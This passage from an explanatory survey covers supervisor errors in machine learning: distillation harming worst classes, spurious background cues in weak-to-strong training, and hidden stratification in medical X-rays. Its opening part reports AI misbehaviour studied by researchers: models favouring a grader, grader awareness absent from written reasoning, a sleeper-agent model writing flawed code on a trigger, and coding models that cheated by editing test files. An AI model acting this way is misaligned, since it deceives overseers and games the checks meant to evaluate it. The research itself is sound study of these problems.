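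The results on coding style do not fit the explanation that later versions had just absorbed the documents better, since better absorption should also have increased the differences in conflicts that did not involve the grader. But the findings come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and fairly simple.

Some of the o3 versions discussed the grader in their written reasoning, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, which monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

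### Are planted errors easier to find?

Errors that researchers plant may be easier to detect than those that arise in ordinary training. If so, these experiments overstate how well the detection methods work. Wen and colleagues found some support for this concern. Earlier researchers had used a probe to detect flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993, but the programs came from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the probe on their own RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than guessing.

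The sleeper agent, however, can write sound code and writes flawed code only in response to the trigger, so its activations may contain a sign that something is wrong. The RLHF-trained model may not have represented its programs as wrong at all, especially if it had learned from incomplete problem descriptions, and a probe cannot find information that the model lacks. The quirky models had also learned to give correct answers, for Alice, so Mallen and colleagues' results are most relevant to copied errors that conflict with something the model has learned. They offer less hope of detecting shared errors that arise because the model hasn't learned the correct answer.

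The way researchers plant an error also affects how easy it is to find. Mallen and colleagues trained most of their models with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's PGR fell from 0.76 to 0.69. In tests on Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered average PGR from 0.63 to 0.41. One type of probe that learns largely without labels dropped from 0.67 to about zero, while the best type fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Natural errors rarely come with uniform wording or a name that signals when they will occur, so the main results for quirky models probably overstate how well probes would work on natural errors.

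Planted beliefs can have the opposite problem. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state a new belief when asked directly but did not always recall it during a practical task. A model cannot act on its grader's preferences if it does not recall them, so the test may underestimate how strongly the model would follow a grader whose preferences it had learned naturally. For the same reason, a result near zero does not show that a model is indifferent to its grader. The documents may also have made one party more believable than another, which could bias a single result in either direction. This bias matters less when comparing early and late versions of o3, because both learned from the same documents.

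In the o3 tests, the researchers planted only the beliefs. The tendency to side with the grader came from OpenAI's training. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to solve coding problems. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers compared each model with its original version on a choice between two ways of building a list in code. The average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other. The method can therefore detect a tendency that its designers did not plant, at least in models that cheat often.

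Planting errors has a practical advantage because the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong, as medical researchers do when they corrupt labels on purpose. Answering the objection directly would require comparing planted and natural errors in the same model, on questions that the model can otherwise answer correctly. None of these studies made that comparison.

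## Supervisors who are worse on one group: distillation and background cues

Supervisors also make systematic errors that nobody planted. A model trained on unbalanced data may do badly on a rare class of image, or on birds photographed against an unusual background. If the test set is labeled by class or background, a tester can score each group separately.

### Average, balanced and worst-group accuracy

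Suppose a test contains 1,000 photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, and 95% of them show the bird against the expected background. That proportion is close to the one in Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers made by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Images | Supervisor | Student D | Student E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 90% | 95% | 88% |
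| Waterbirds on water | 250 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Average accuracy | | 85.1% | 92.2% | 84.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 65% | 73.75% | 75.75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 40% | 65% |

Average accuracy counts every image equally, so small groups have little effect on it. Student E is much better than the supervisor on unusual backgrounds, but its average is slightly lower because it loses two points on the 700 landbirds on land.

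Balanced accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies. It gives one waterbird on land as much weight as 70 landbirds on land, but a gain in one group can still hide a loss in another. Student D's balanced accuracy is well above the supervisor's, even though the student does worse than the supervisor on waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy gives only the lowest group's score and doesn't identify the group. The supervisor and Student D both score 40%, the supervisor on landbirds on water and Student D on waterbirds on land. Student D matches or beats its supervisor on all three measures but does worse on one of the four groups, which only the separate group accuracies show. That group has ten images, so the drop is a single photograph, and a real tester would need more data before relying on it. None of these measures helps with subsets that nobody has labelled.

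### Distillation on ImageNet

Distillation trains a student on the probabilities that a supervisor assigns to the possible answers, often together with the true labels. Developers mostly use it to make a small model from a large one. The usual loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, true label) + α × CE(student, supervisor's probabilities)

where CE is cross-entropy and α is the weight on the supervisor. The supervisor here is usually at least as good as the student, so researchers compare the student with an identical model trained on true labels alone, the same control that separates copied errors from shared ones.

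*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When supervisor and student were both ResNet-34 networks, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.42 points. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 2.60 points, although the supervisor's probabilities had a weight of only 0.2 in the training loss. Ten classes are 1% of the total, so this drop lowered the average by less than 0.03 points. Balanced accuracy would not have revealed the drop either, because it equals average accuracy when every class has the same number of test images.

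The researchers tried six pairings of larger and smaller networks. The worst ten classes lost accuracy in all six, by between 0.43 and 3.80 points, while the average changed by less than half a point in either direction. (They picked out the worst ten separately for each model, so the two sets of classes need not be the same.)

Distillation did no such harm on some other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, it raised average accuracy by 1.93 points and accuracy on the worst class by 3.33 points. The harm appeared when the researchers removed training images to make some classes up to 100 times rarer than others. Average accuracy still rose, by 2.17 points, but accuracy on the worst ten classes fell from 2.33% to 0.87%. On a similarly unbalanced dataset with only ten classes, though, accuracy on the worst class rose by 4.40 points. Lukasik and colleagues conclude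 that rarity alone doesn't predict harm, since a model can learn some classes from a few examples.

A follow-up study, *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022), supports the general pattern. It found no harm on CIFAR-100, but on TinyImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet, distillation raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 59.7% while worst-class accuracy fell from 10.8% to 4.2%. On the unbalanced ten-class dataset, worst-class accuracy fell from 57.3% to 36.7%, whereas the earlier study found the opposite with the same type of network. Small differences in training may therefore determine whether accuracy on a rare class rises or falls.

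### Many classes change, and not always for the worse

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained five copies of each model to see which class accuracies changed by more than chance would explain, after adjusting for the change in overall accuracy. In the most extreme comparison, 41% of classes differed significantly between supervisor and student. Some of the smaller counts mean little, because about 5 classes in 100 would appear to change by chance at the 5% significance level they used. On CIFAR-100 at a low temperature, for example, 5 classes differed between students trained with and without a supervisor. On ImageNet, where chance would produce about 50, between 77 and 215 classes differed at temperatures from 2 to 5.

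Temperature is a setting that flattens the supervisor's probabilities. If the supervisor gives one answer 70% and another 20%, the first is 3.5 times as likely, and a temperature of 4 reduces this ratio to 3.5^(1/4), or about 1.4. The order of the answers stays the same, so a higher temperature makes a wrong answer less confident without correcting it. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that higher temperatures reduced differences in treatment between demographic groups, sometimes below the supervisor's level. The benefit did not extend to temperatures of 20 and above.

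A gap between groups can also widen when every group improves. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit of a model that predicts whether people in the UCI Adult census dataset have high incomes. After distillation, the student correctly identified a larger share of high earners in each of the four racial groups tested. But the largest gap in error rates between racial groups grew from 0.431 to 0.490, because some groups improved more than others. The corresponding gap between men and women shrank from 0.093 to 0.080.

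### What happened to Asian men and Black women

Lukasik and colleagues used the same census data to test groups defined by race and sex. Their supervisor combined 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree. In the headline results, accuracy rose by 3.10 points overall but fell by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women. The detailed results show that the labels "Asian men" and "Black women" are too broad.

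The overall figure is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for people with high and low incomes. Distillation raised accuracy by 7.4 points for high earners and lowered it by 1.2 points for low earners, so balanced accuracy rose by 3.1 points. Only 24% of people in the data have high incomes, so ordinary accuracy would have risen by about 0.9 points (0.24 × 7.4 − 0.76 × 1.2).

The group figures also apply to only one income class each.

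| Change in accuracy (points) | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| All men | −2.2 | +8.4 |
| All women | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men | −5.9 | +19.6 |
| Black women | −0.1 | −2.4 |

The student had become more likely to classify Asian men as high earners, which raised accuracy for those who were and lowered it for those who weren't. Whether that is a loss for the group depends on how many people are in each class and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The harm to Black women is clearer, because accuracy fell in both classes, though only slightly in the larger one. The biggest drop, 66.7 points, was for high-earning American Indian women, but a change of exactly two-thirds suggests that the group had only a few people.

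These results show that the benefits were uneven, but they are weak evidence of copying. Lukasik and colleagues report the supervisor's balanced accuracy (81.8%) but not its accuracy for each group, so we can't tell whether the student learned its new mistakes from the supervisor.

### How a confident mistake reaches the student

The evidence of copying is better for the unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Lukasik and colleagues sorted its 100 classes into ten sets according to the supervisor's accuracy, then calculated the supervisor's average margin for each set. The margin is the probability the supervisor gives to the correct answer minus the highest probability it gives to any wrong one. A large negative margin means the supervisor is confidently wrong.

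The average margin was negative in five of the ten sets. In these, the student was generally even less accurate than the supervisor. It copied much of the supervisor's misplaced confidence and amplified some of its errors.

Suppose a supervisor looks at a jaguar and gives "leopard" 70% and "jaguar" 20%. If α is 0.2, the combined training target is 84% jaguar and 14% leopard, so the true label still dominates. If α is 0.9, the target is 28% jaguar and 63% leopard, and the student learns the wrong answer. If the supervisor had been less confident in its mistake, giving leopard 35% and jaguar 30%, the target at α = 0.9 would have been 37% jaguar and 31.5% leopard, with the true label still ahead.

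This calculation doesn't explain how the student copies the supervisor's mistakes when it may be trained on few outright errors. Large networks often classify nearly all of their own training images correctly, and the student usually learns from the same images. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a student that learns to imitate the supervisor's probabilities on those images will also behave like the supervisor on new ones, including in the classes where the supervisor does badly.

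An experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests that imitation of this kind depends on how closely the supervisor has fitted its training labels. One supervisor classified 99.98% of its TinyImageNet training images correctly. Distillation raised students' agreement with its test mistakes by only about 0.2 points compared with the controls. The researchers then trained a second supervisor on randomly altered images. Its training accuracy was only 84%, but its test accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 60.5% for the first. Distillation raised agreement with the second supervisor's mistakes by about 12 points, probably because its probabilities differed more from the true labels.

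The gain in average accuracy may come from softer labels rather than from the supervisor's knowledge of the images. In the same experiment, students reached at most 64.4%, while controls trained with equal probabilities for every class reached up to 65.7%. Equal probabilities contain no information about the images and only discourage overconfidence. A student could therefore gain accuracy from softer labels while losing some of it by copying the supervisor's mistakes.

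Repeating distillation can further reduce accuracy on the worst classes. Lukasik and colleagues used the student as the supervisor for a new student, then did so again. Accuracy on the ten worst classes was 3.0% with true labels alone, 0.9% after one round of distillation, and 0% after two rounds and after three. Average accuracy after three rounds was 44.8%, compared with 44.2% with true labels alone.

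### Trusting the supervisor less where it is unreliable

If the harm comes from classes on which the supervisor is confidently wrong, a developer can give the supervisor less influence there. Lukasik and colleagues replaced the single weight α with a separate weight for each class. They set aside part of the training data, trained a supervisor on the rest, and measured the average probability, m, that it gave to the correct answer for held-out images of each class. With L classes, the weight is

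α for the class = m − (1 − m)/(L − 1), or 0 if this is negative

The second term is the average probability given to each wrong class. With 100 classes it is very small, so a class with m = 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.90 and one with m = 0.1 gets about 0.09. The remaining weight goes to the true labels.

The table gives average accuracy, followed by accuracy on the worst ten classes.

| | True labels only | Ordinary distillation | Separate class weights |
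|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% / 52.1% | 75.2% / 54.7% | 75.4% / 56.4% |
| Unbalanced CIFAR-100 | 43.2% / 2.3% | 45.4% / 0.9% | 48.6% / 4.2% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 76.4% / 23.6% | 76.4% / 22.0% | 76.6% / 23.2% |

The remedy worked best on unbalanced CIFAR-100, where it improved both figures. On ImageNet it recovered most of the loss in the worst classes but left their accuracy slightly below that of the model trained without a supervisor. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet it did not improve accuracy on the worst 100 classes, which stayed at 1.1%, compared with 1.4% for training on true labels alone.

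When the researchers shuffled the weights between classes on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. The benefit depended on reducing the supervisor's influence in the right classes, not just overall. Doing this requires true labels to measure the supervisor's reliability and to replace its answers. In weak-to-strong training the developer doesn't have these labels, so the Claude agents' EM Posterior method had to rely on indirect signs.

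Wang and colleagues tried to raise worst-class accuracy directly. During training, their method repeatedly increases the weight of whichever classes have the highest loss on a validation set. On TinyImageNet, this raised the student's worst-class accuracy from 4.2% with ordinary distillation to 17.8%. But average accuracy dropped from 59.7% to 47.8%, which is hard to justify unless the worst class matters a great deal.

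They also found that a supervisor with better worst-class accuracy doesn't necessarily produce a student with better worst-class accuracy. Training the supervisor to do well on its worst class raised its accuracy there from 10.8% to 16.3%. But a student trained from that supervisor by the same worst-class method scored only 6.0%, compared with 17.8% when trained from the ordinary supervisor. According to their theory, this can happen because the student needs probabilities that accurately reflect how likely each answer is, and training the supervisor to favour difficult classes can distort them.

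### When the student is biased and the supervisor is not

A student can also do badly on a group that its supervisor handles well. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) studied models that predict whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, so a model can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. Lee and Lee trained their supervisor to do well on its worst group, but trained the students on the original, unbalanced images.

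| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| Student, true labels only | 95.9% | 44.1% |
| Student, half true labels and half supervisor | 95.6% | 62.0% |
| Student, supervisor only | 93.7% | 84.4% |

The student in the third row beats its supervisor by 2.7 points on average but loses 28.7 points on the worst group. This weakness came from training on unbalanced images with their true labels, which made the student more likely to use gender as a shortcut, and not from copying the supervisor. The more weight the supervisor had, the less the student relied on that shortcut. Lukasik and colleagues' remedy reduces the supervisor's influence on classes where it does badly, but doing that here would have lowered accuracy on the worst group. A developer has to know how the supervisor performs on each group before deciding how much weight to give it.

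Even a student trained only on the supervisor's answers didn't match the supervisor's worst-group accuracy. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) similarly reports that students generally agree with their supervisors on familiar data but often diverge when the data change. Lee and Lee had more success by giving the student the supervisor's final layer and training the other layers to match the supervisor's internal features. They also gave extra weight to images that an ordinary model had misclassified. This method brought worst-group accuracy to 89.5%.

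### Weak supervisors misled by backgrounds

In weak-to-strong training, unbalanced data can affect both models. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, distinguish two minority shares:

- s is the share of minority images, such as waterbirds on land, in the labelled data used to train the supervisor.
- u is the share of minority images in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student.

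Liu and colleagues found that giving a student balanced data, the obvious way to protect it from a biased supervisor, usually reduces its gain. They tested up to ten pairs of vision models on each of four datasets: Waterbirds, faces in which age and gender are linked, cats and dogs shown indoors or outdoors, and objects with matching or random backgrounds. In the original training sets, s was between 0 and 5%. They kept the models' pretrained features fixed and trained only the final classifier.

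Their "average" accuracy is measured on test sets with equal numbers in each group, so it is balanced accuracy in the sense used above. The table shows how often the student's gain over its supervisor rose or fell as u increased. The last dataset has no clearly defined worst group, which leaves 30 comparisons instead of 40.

| Supervisor's training data | Change in student's data | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
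|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (s = 50%) | u raised from 0 | Gain rose in 36 of 40 | Gain rose in 29 of 30 |
| Unbalanced (s = 0 to 5%) | u raised from s to 50% | Gain fell in 32 of 40 | Gain fell in 22 of 30 |

A student can still outperform a biased supervisor when the gain falls, even if the student's data are just as unbalanced. When both models had the original, unbalanced data, the gain averaged over all pairs was positive for balanced accuracy on every dataset, and for worst-group accuracy on every dataset where it could be measured.

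### Why the two shares should match

A supervisor that relies on backgrounds will mislabel many waterbirds on land. If these images make up 5% of the student's data, they produce few wrong labels, which the labels on ordinary images mostly contradict. If images with unusual backgrounds make up half the data, the student trains on many more examples of the supervisor's systematic mistake.

Liu and colleagues' theory gives a more general reason that also applies when the supervisor's data is balanced and the student's is not. It assumes that the models predict a number and that the supervisor learned from a limited set of noisy labels. Under these assumptions, the supervisor's errors are smallest on a mix of images like the one it trained on. A student that represents backgrounds completely differently can't reproduce how the supervisor's predictions vary with the background. It learns the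 supervisor's average behaviour across the student's training images, so the mix of those images should resemble the mix the supervisor handles best.

With plenty of images for the student and a balanced test, the errors in this case are proportional to

supervisor's error: k + D(0.5 − s)²

student's error: 1 + D(u − s)²

Here k is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and D measures how different the two groups' backgrounds are. Suppose k is 2, D is 20 and s is 0.4. The supervisor's error is then 2.2. If u is also 0.4, the student's error is 1, less than half the supervisor's. If u is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. The mismatch between s and u adds 1.8 to the student's error, and more data from the same mix would not remove it.

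If the two models represent backgrounds similarly, the student copies more of the supervisor's error and the gain tends to be smaller. The best value of u may then also differ from s. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gained less from supervisors similar to themselves.

The theory probably overstates the penalty for a mismatch. It treats a change in the minority share as a small shift in every image's background, whereas real data contain two distinct groups of images. Allowing for the variation between the groups makes the penalty grow more slowly when D is large. The experiments are therefore better evidence that mismatches matter than the formula's prediction of exactly when a gain becomes a loss.

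### Retraining on confident examples

A developer may not be able to match the two shares, especially if nobody has recorded which images belong to the minority. Liu and colleagues' remedy doesn't need this information for training:

1. Train the student on the supervisor's labels in the usual way.
2. Keep the images on which the student is most confident, for example the top 40%.
3. Retrain the student on these images and the supervisor's labels for them, with a loss that limits the penalty for rejecting a label.

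The new loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. When p is 1%, ordinary cross-entropy gives a penalty of 4.6, which keeps rising as p approaches zero. With q at 0.7, the new loss gives a penalty of about 1.4, which is close to its maximum. A wrong label therefore does less to change a correct answer that the student is confident in.

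The next table compares retrained students with students that had only the usual training. The figures are relative improvements, so a rise from 40% to 44% accuracy would count as 10%.

| | Balanced supervisor data, unbalanced student data: worst group / balanced accuracy | Unbalanced supervisor data, balanced student data: worst group / balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10.1% / 6.3% | 32.2% / 7.7% |
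| Faces | 4.1% / 5.5% | 3.6% / 3.1% |
| Cats and dogs | 11.8% / 10.5% | 3.7% / 4.5% |

Both measures improved on average in every setting, and balanced accuracy improved for 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, including the fourth dataset. On Waterbirds, the method also did better than the confidence loss from the GPT-4 experiments. The improvements are measured against the ordinary student, though, so they don't show how often the retrained student beats its supervisor on the worst group.

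When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, the most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. The method therefore improved accuracy on minority images by removing most of those images, along with their wrong labels, from training. When the researchers retrained on all the images instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 8.6 points lower. Like the Overlap Density filter, this method can let systematic mistakes through. It can keep wrong labels that the student has already learned to repeat confidently.

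## Hidden subsets in medical images: hip fractures, bones and collapsed lungs

Every image in the waterbird experiments had a group label, so the researchers could score each group separately. Medical datasets rarely have such detailed labels. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, near the centre of the lung or at its edge, and a model may find some of these far more reliably than others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020, first released in 2019) measured this problem, called hidden stratification, in X-rays of hips, arms and chests.

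### Looking for subsets that nobody has labelled

The paper describes three ways to find hidden subsets. In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subclasses matter and label them in the test set. This gives a score for each listed subclass, but it is slow and misses any subclass the experts left out. In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. This requires no list, but the expert has to notice the pattern, and a rare subset may produce only a few mistakes. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar cases and compares the groups' error rates. An expert still has to look at each group and work out what it contains.

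The researchers first tested schema completion on the CIFAR-100 images, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader categories of five. They trained a network on the broad categories only, then measured its accuracy on each class. Accuracy on the worst class in a category could be more than 30 points lower than on the category as a whole. To check how much of the variation between classes was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the class labels within each category. This reduced the variance between classes by 66% on average, which means that most of the original variance came from real differences between the classes.

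They then damaged the training data for one class at a time. The table shows accuracy at naming the broad category.

| | Original data | Three-quarters of the class removed | A quarter of the class's labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| All marine mammals | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |
| All large outdoor scenes | 87% | 82% | 82% |

When a quarter of the mountain labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains but by only 5 on outdoor scenes overall. These wrong labels were random, and students usually overcome random mistakes most easily. Mistakes planted consistently in one patient group's labels are a harder test.

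### Hip fractures

The hip model detected fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its overall sensitivity, the share of real fractures it flagged, was 0.981. A radiologist had labelled the 643 fractures by location and by how visible they were, which made schema completion possible. Sensitivity was 0.911 on cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 0.900 on subtle ones.

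These figures still look high, but the model missed subtle and cervical fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. By these rates, it missed about 12 fractures in total. Roughly 7 of those were among the 81 cervical fractures, which made up 13% of all fractures but more than half of the misses. The rate for subtle fractures is less certain because there were only 38 of them, of which the model missed about 4, but both differences were statistically significant.

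Sensitivity depends on the threshold at which the model flags a fracture, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. AUC, called AUROC in the language-model experiments, is here the chance that a fracture gets a higher score than a healthy hip. The overall AUC was 0.994, and the AUCs for the weaker subclasses were not significantly different from it. With the threshold low enough to flag half of the healthy hips, the model found every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle ones. It therefore ranked most of these fractures above healthy hips, but some still scored too low to be flagged at the threshold in use.

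Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the weak spots to rarity and faint visual signs. They describe the dataset as high quality, and nothing suggests that the training labels caused them. If their explanation is right, the misses are shared errors.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A lung can collapse when air gets between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) examined ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. About 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax showed a drain, and in many of those the lung no longer looked collapsed. The labels came from a program that searched radiologists' reports for keywords, so that program was the supervisor for models trained on the collection.

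A radiologist auditing the errors of one such model noticed that patients without drains were unusually common among the pneumothorax cases it had missed. Labelling the whole test set for drains confirmed the pattern. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The patients without drains matter most because nobody has treated them yet. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a working drain is at almost no further risk from it. The model was therefore best at finding the patients who had the least need of it because they were already being treated. One likely use for such a model is to move urgent X-rays up the queue. At the hospital studied in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), images showing a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a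 report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. A model that mainly recognises drains would move patients who already have one ahead of those who still need treatment.

The figure of 0.77 needs some caution, because the labels were also worst for patients without drains. When Oakden-Rayner checked 50 of the images labelled as pneumothorax, the label was right for 90% of them overall but for only 60% of those without a drain. The researchers added drain labels to the test set, but they don't describe correcting its pneumothorax labels. If 40% of the "collapsed" lungs in the group without drains were really normal, even a perfect detector would rank those no higher than other normal images, and its AUC would be about

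0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

On that reading, a score of 0.77 is close to the best possible. But the 60% figure comes from only about ten images, so the true maximum could be well above or below 0.80.

Rueckel and colleagues provide better evidence that drains mislead models. Their radiologists annotated 3,062 X-rays for collapsed lungs and drains instead of relying on keyword labels. The team compared several models, including two trained partly on images in which people had traced the edge of the collapsed lung. These outlines were on 47% of the collapsed-lung images used to train one model and on all of those used to train the other. The table gives AUCs for patients with one collapsed lung.

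| | 47% outlined | 100% outlined |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (507 images) | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain (170 images) | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| All 677 images | 0.726 | 0.877 |

The gap between patients with and without drains shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. For collapses of more than a centimetre, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The outlines probably helped by directing the model to the lung instead of the tube. But the better model also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

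When every subset is compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is the average of the subsets' AUCs, weighted by size. With 75% of the images showing drains, this gives 0.726 and 0.877 for the two models, as reported. As with average accuracy, a small subset therefore has little effect on it. (The ChestX-ray14 figures don't combine this neatly. A split of 80% to 20% would give about 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the comparisons probably differed in some way.)

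### Bone X-rays labelled "normal"

The best candidate for a copied error comes from MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 X-rays of fingers, hands, arms and shoulders. Radiologists labelled each patient's set of images "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. The dataset's documentation doesn't define "abnormal", so each radiologist had to decide what it covered.

Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 of these cases without seeing the original labels. The original radiologists had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age. The Stanford team suggested privately that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean "normal for age". This would explain the pattern, but the dataset doesn't include patients' ages, so nobody outside the team can check it.

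Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the original labels of 13,942 other cases and tested it on these 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and only 0.76 for joint disease. The next table compares label quality with the model's sensitivity at a threshold that flags half of the normal cases.

| | Share of abnormal cases | Original label "abnormal" | Flagged by the model |
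|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 30% | 92% | 89% |
| Metal implants | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Joint disease | 43% | 60% | 80% |

The model did worst on joint disease, the condition with the worst labels, as it would if it had learned the radiologists' habit of passing over worn joints. Rarity can't be the reason, because joint disease was the most common of the three abnormalities.

However, the signs of joint disease are also subtle. The model found metal implants more easily than fractures, even though implants were rarer and had less accurate labels, because metal is far brighter on an X-ray than bone. So a model trained on perfect labels might still have struggled with joint disease. The experiment didn't include such a model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the low AUC came from copied errors and how much from shared ones.

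Splitting the joint-disease cases by their original label would be a useful intermediate step. Suppose the AUC was 0.90 for the 60% that radiologists had marked abnormal and 0.55 for the 40% they had passed as normal. The average would be 0.76, the same as if the model had scored 0.76 on both groups. Unequal scores would fit copying better but wouldn't prove it, because the radiologists probably missed the mildest cases, which are also the hardest to see. Retraining the same network on corrected labels would be a more direct test.

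The radiologists may not have made a mistake. If "normal" meant "normal for age", many of these labels were right by the radiologists' own standard, and the model had learned their convention. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the weakness is unlikely to harm patients, since joint disease is rarely urgent or unexpected, but it would matter to a hospital that bought the model expecting it to find arthritis.

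The published overall AUC and the AUC for joint disease were probably calculated with different reference labels or different normal cases. If 43% of the abnormal cases have joint disease and the AUC on them is 0.76, the overall AUC can't exceed 0.90, even if the model ranks every other abnormal case perfectly. The reported figure is 0.91. The overall AUC may have been calculated with the original labels, which count many missed cases of joint disease as correct.

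### Searching for failing subsets automatically

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find their hidden subsets with k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups, each centered on its own average. They clustered the test images of one class by the features the model computes just before giving its answer. They tried two to five groups and looked for a pair of large groups with very different error rates.

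The method largely recovered the known split between collapsed-lung images with drains and those without. Only 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The method failed on MURA, where images with joint disease made up 12% of one group and 8% of the other, a difference too small to alert anyone.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate search that also describes what it finds. It has three steps:

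1. A separate model, trained on images paired with text, turns each test image into a list of numbers. The same model can turn phrases into lists of the same kind, so an image of a snowy road lies close to the words "snowy road".
2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups. It assumes that the images in a group look alike, tend to have the same label and tend to get the same prediction from the model under test.
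3. For each group, Domino averages the lists of numbers and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase closest to what remains, out of thousands of candidates.

In the second step, the chance that an image belongs to a group is proportional to

size of group × fit of image × (share with this label × share with this prediction)^γ

where γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the image's appearance. Take an X-ray labelled "collapsed" that the model calls healthy, and two groups of equal size. In both groups, 90% of the images have the label "collapsed". The model calls 10% of the first group healthy and 80% of the second. Suppose the image looks three times as typical of the first group. With γ at 0, only appearance counts, and the image has a 75% chance of belonging to the first group. With γ at 1, the two groups score 3 × 0.9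 × 0.1 = 0.27 and 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the image has a 73% chance of belonging to the second, where the model misses most cases.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with a known weak subset, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some subsets were rare in training, some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the correct answer, as with collapsed lungs that had no chest drain, and some had up to 30% of their labels wrong. Domino found the subset in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase named the subset correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of subset. Domino may be somewhat better than these figures show, because a trained model can have other weak subsets that the researchers didn't know about, and finding one of those didn't count as a success.

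On photographs, using features from the model under test in the first step did nearly 15 points worse than using those from the separate image-and-text model. The gap was much smaller when the model under test relied on a misleading cue, since a model has to represent a cue to use it. That may explain why k-means could find the drains but not the joint disease, because a model that has never learned to detect worn joints is unlikely to group them separately.

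Recent methods are meant to make the groups easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its answer on them, and it looks for failing subsets among those concepts. Its groups are tied to what the model has learned, but the developer needs a suitable set of concepts and has to train this extra model.

### Do people understand what the search finds?

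A group of failed images is useful only if someone can work out what went wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this, using 15 computer science students and a model that detects everyday objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model seemed to fail, for example "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino, some from another search method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes.

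The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description, and found enough for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
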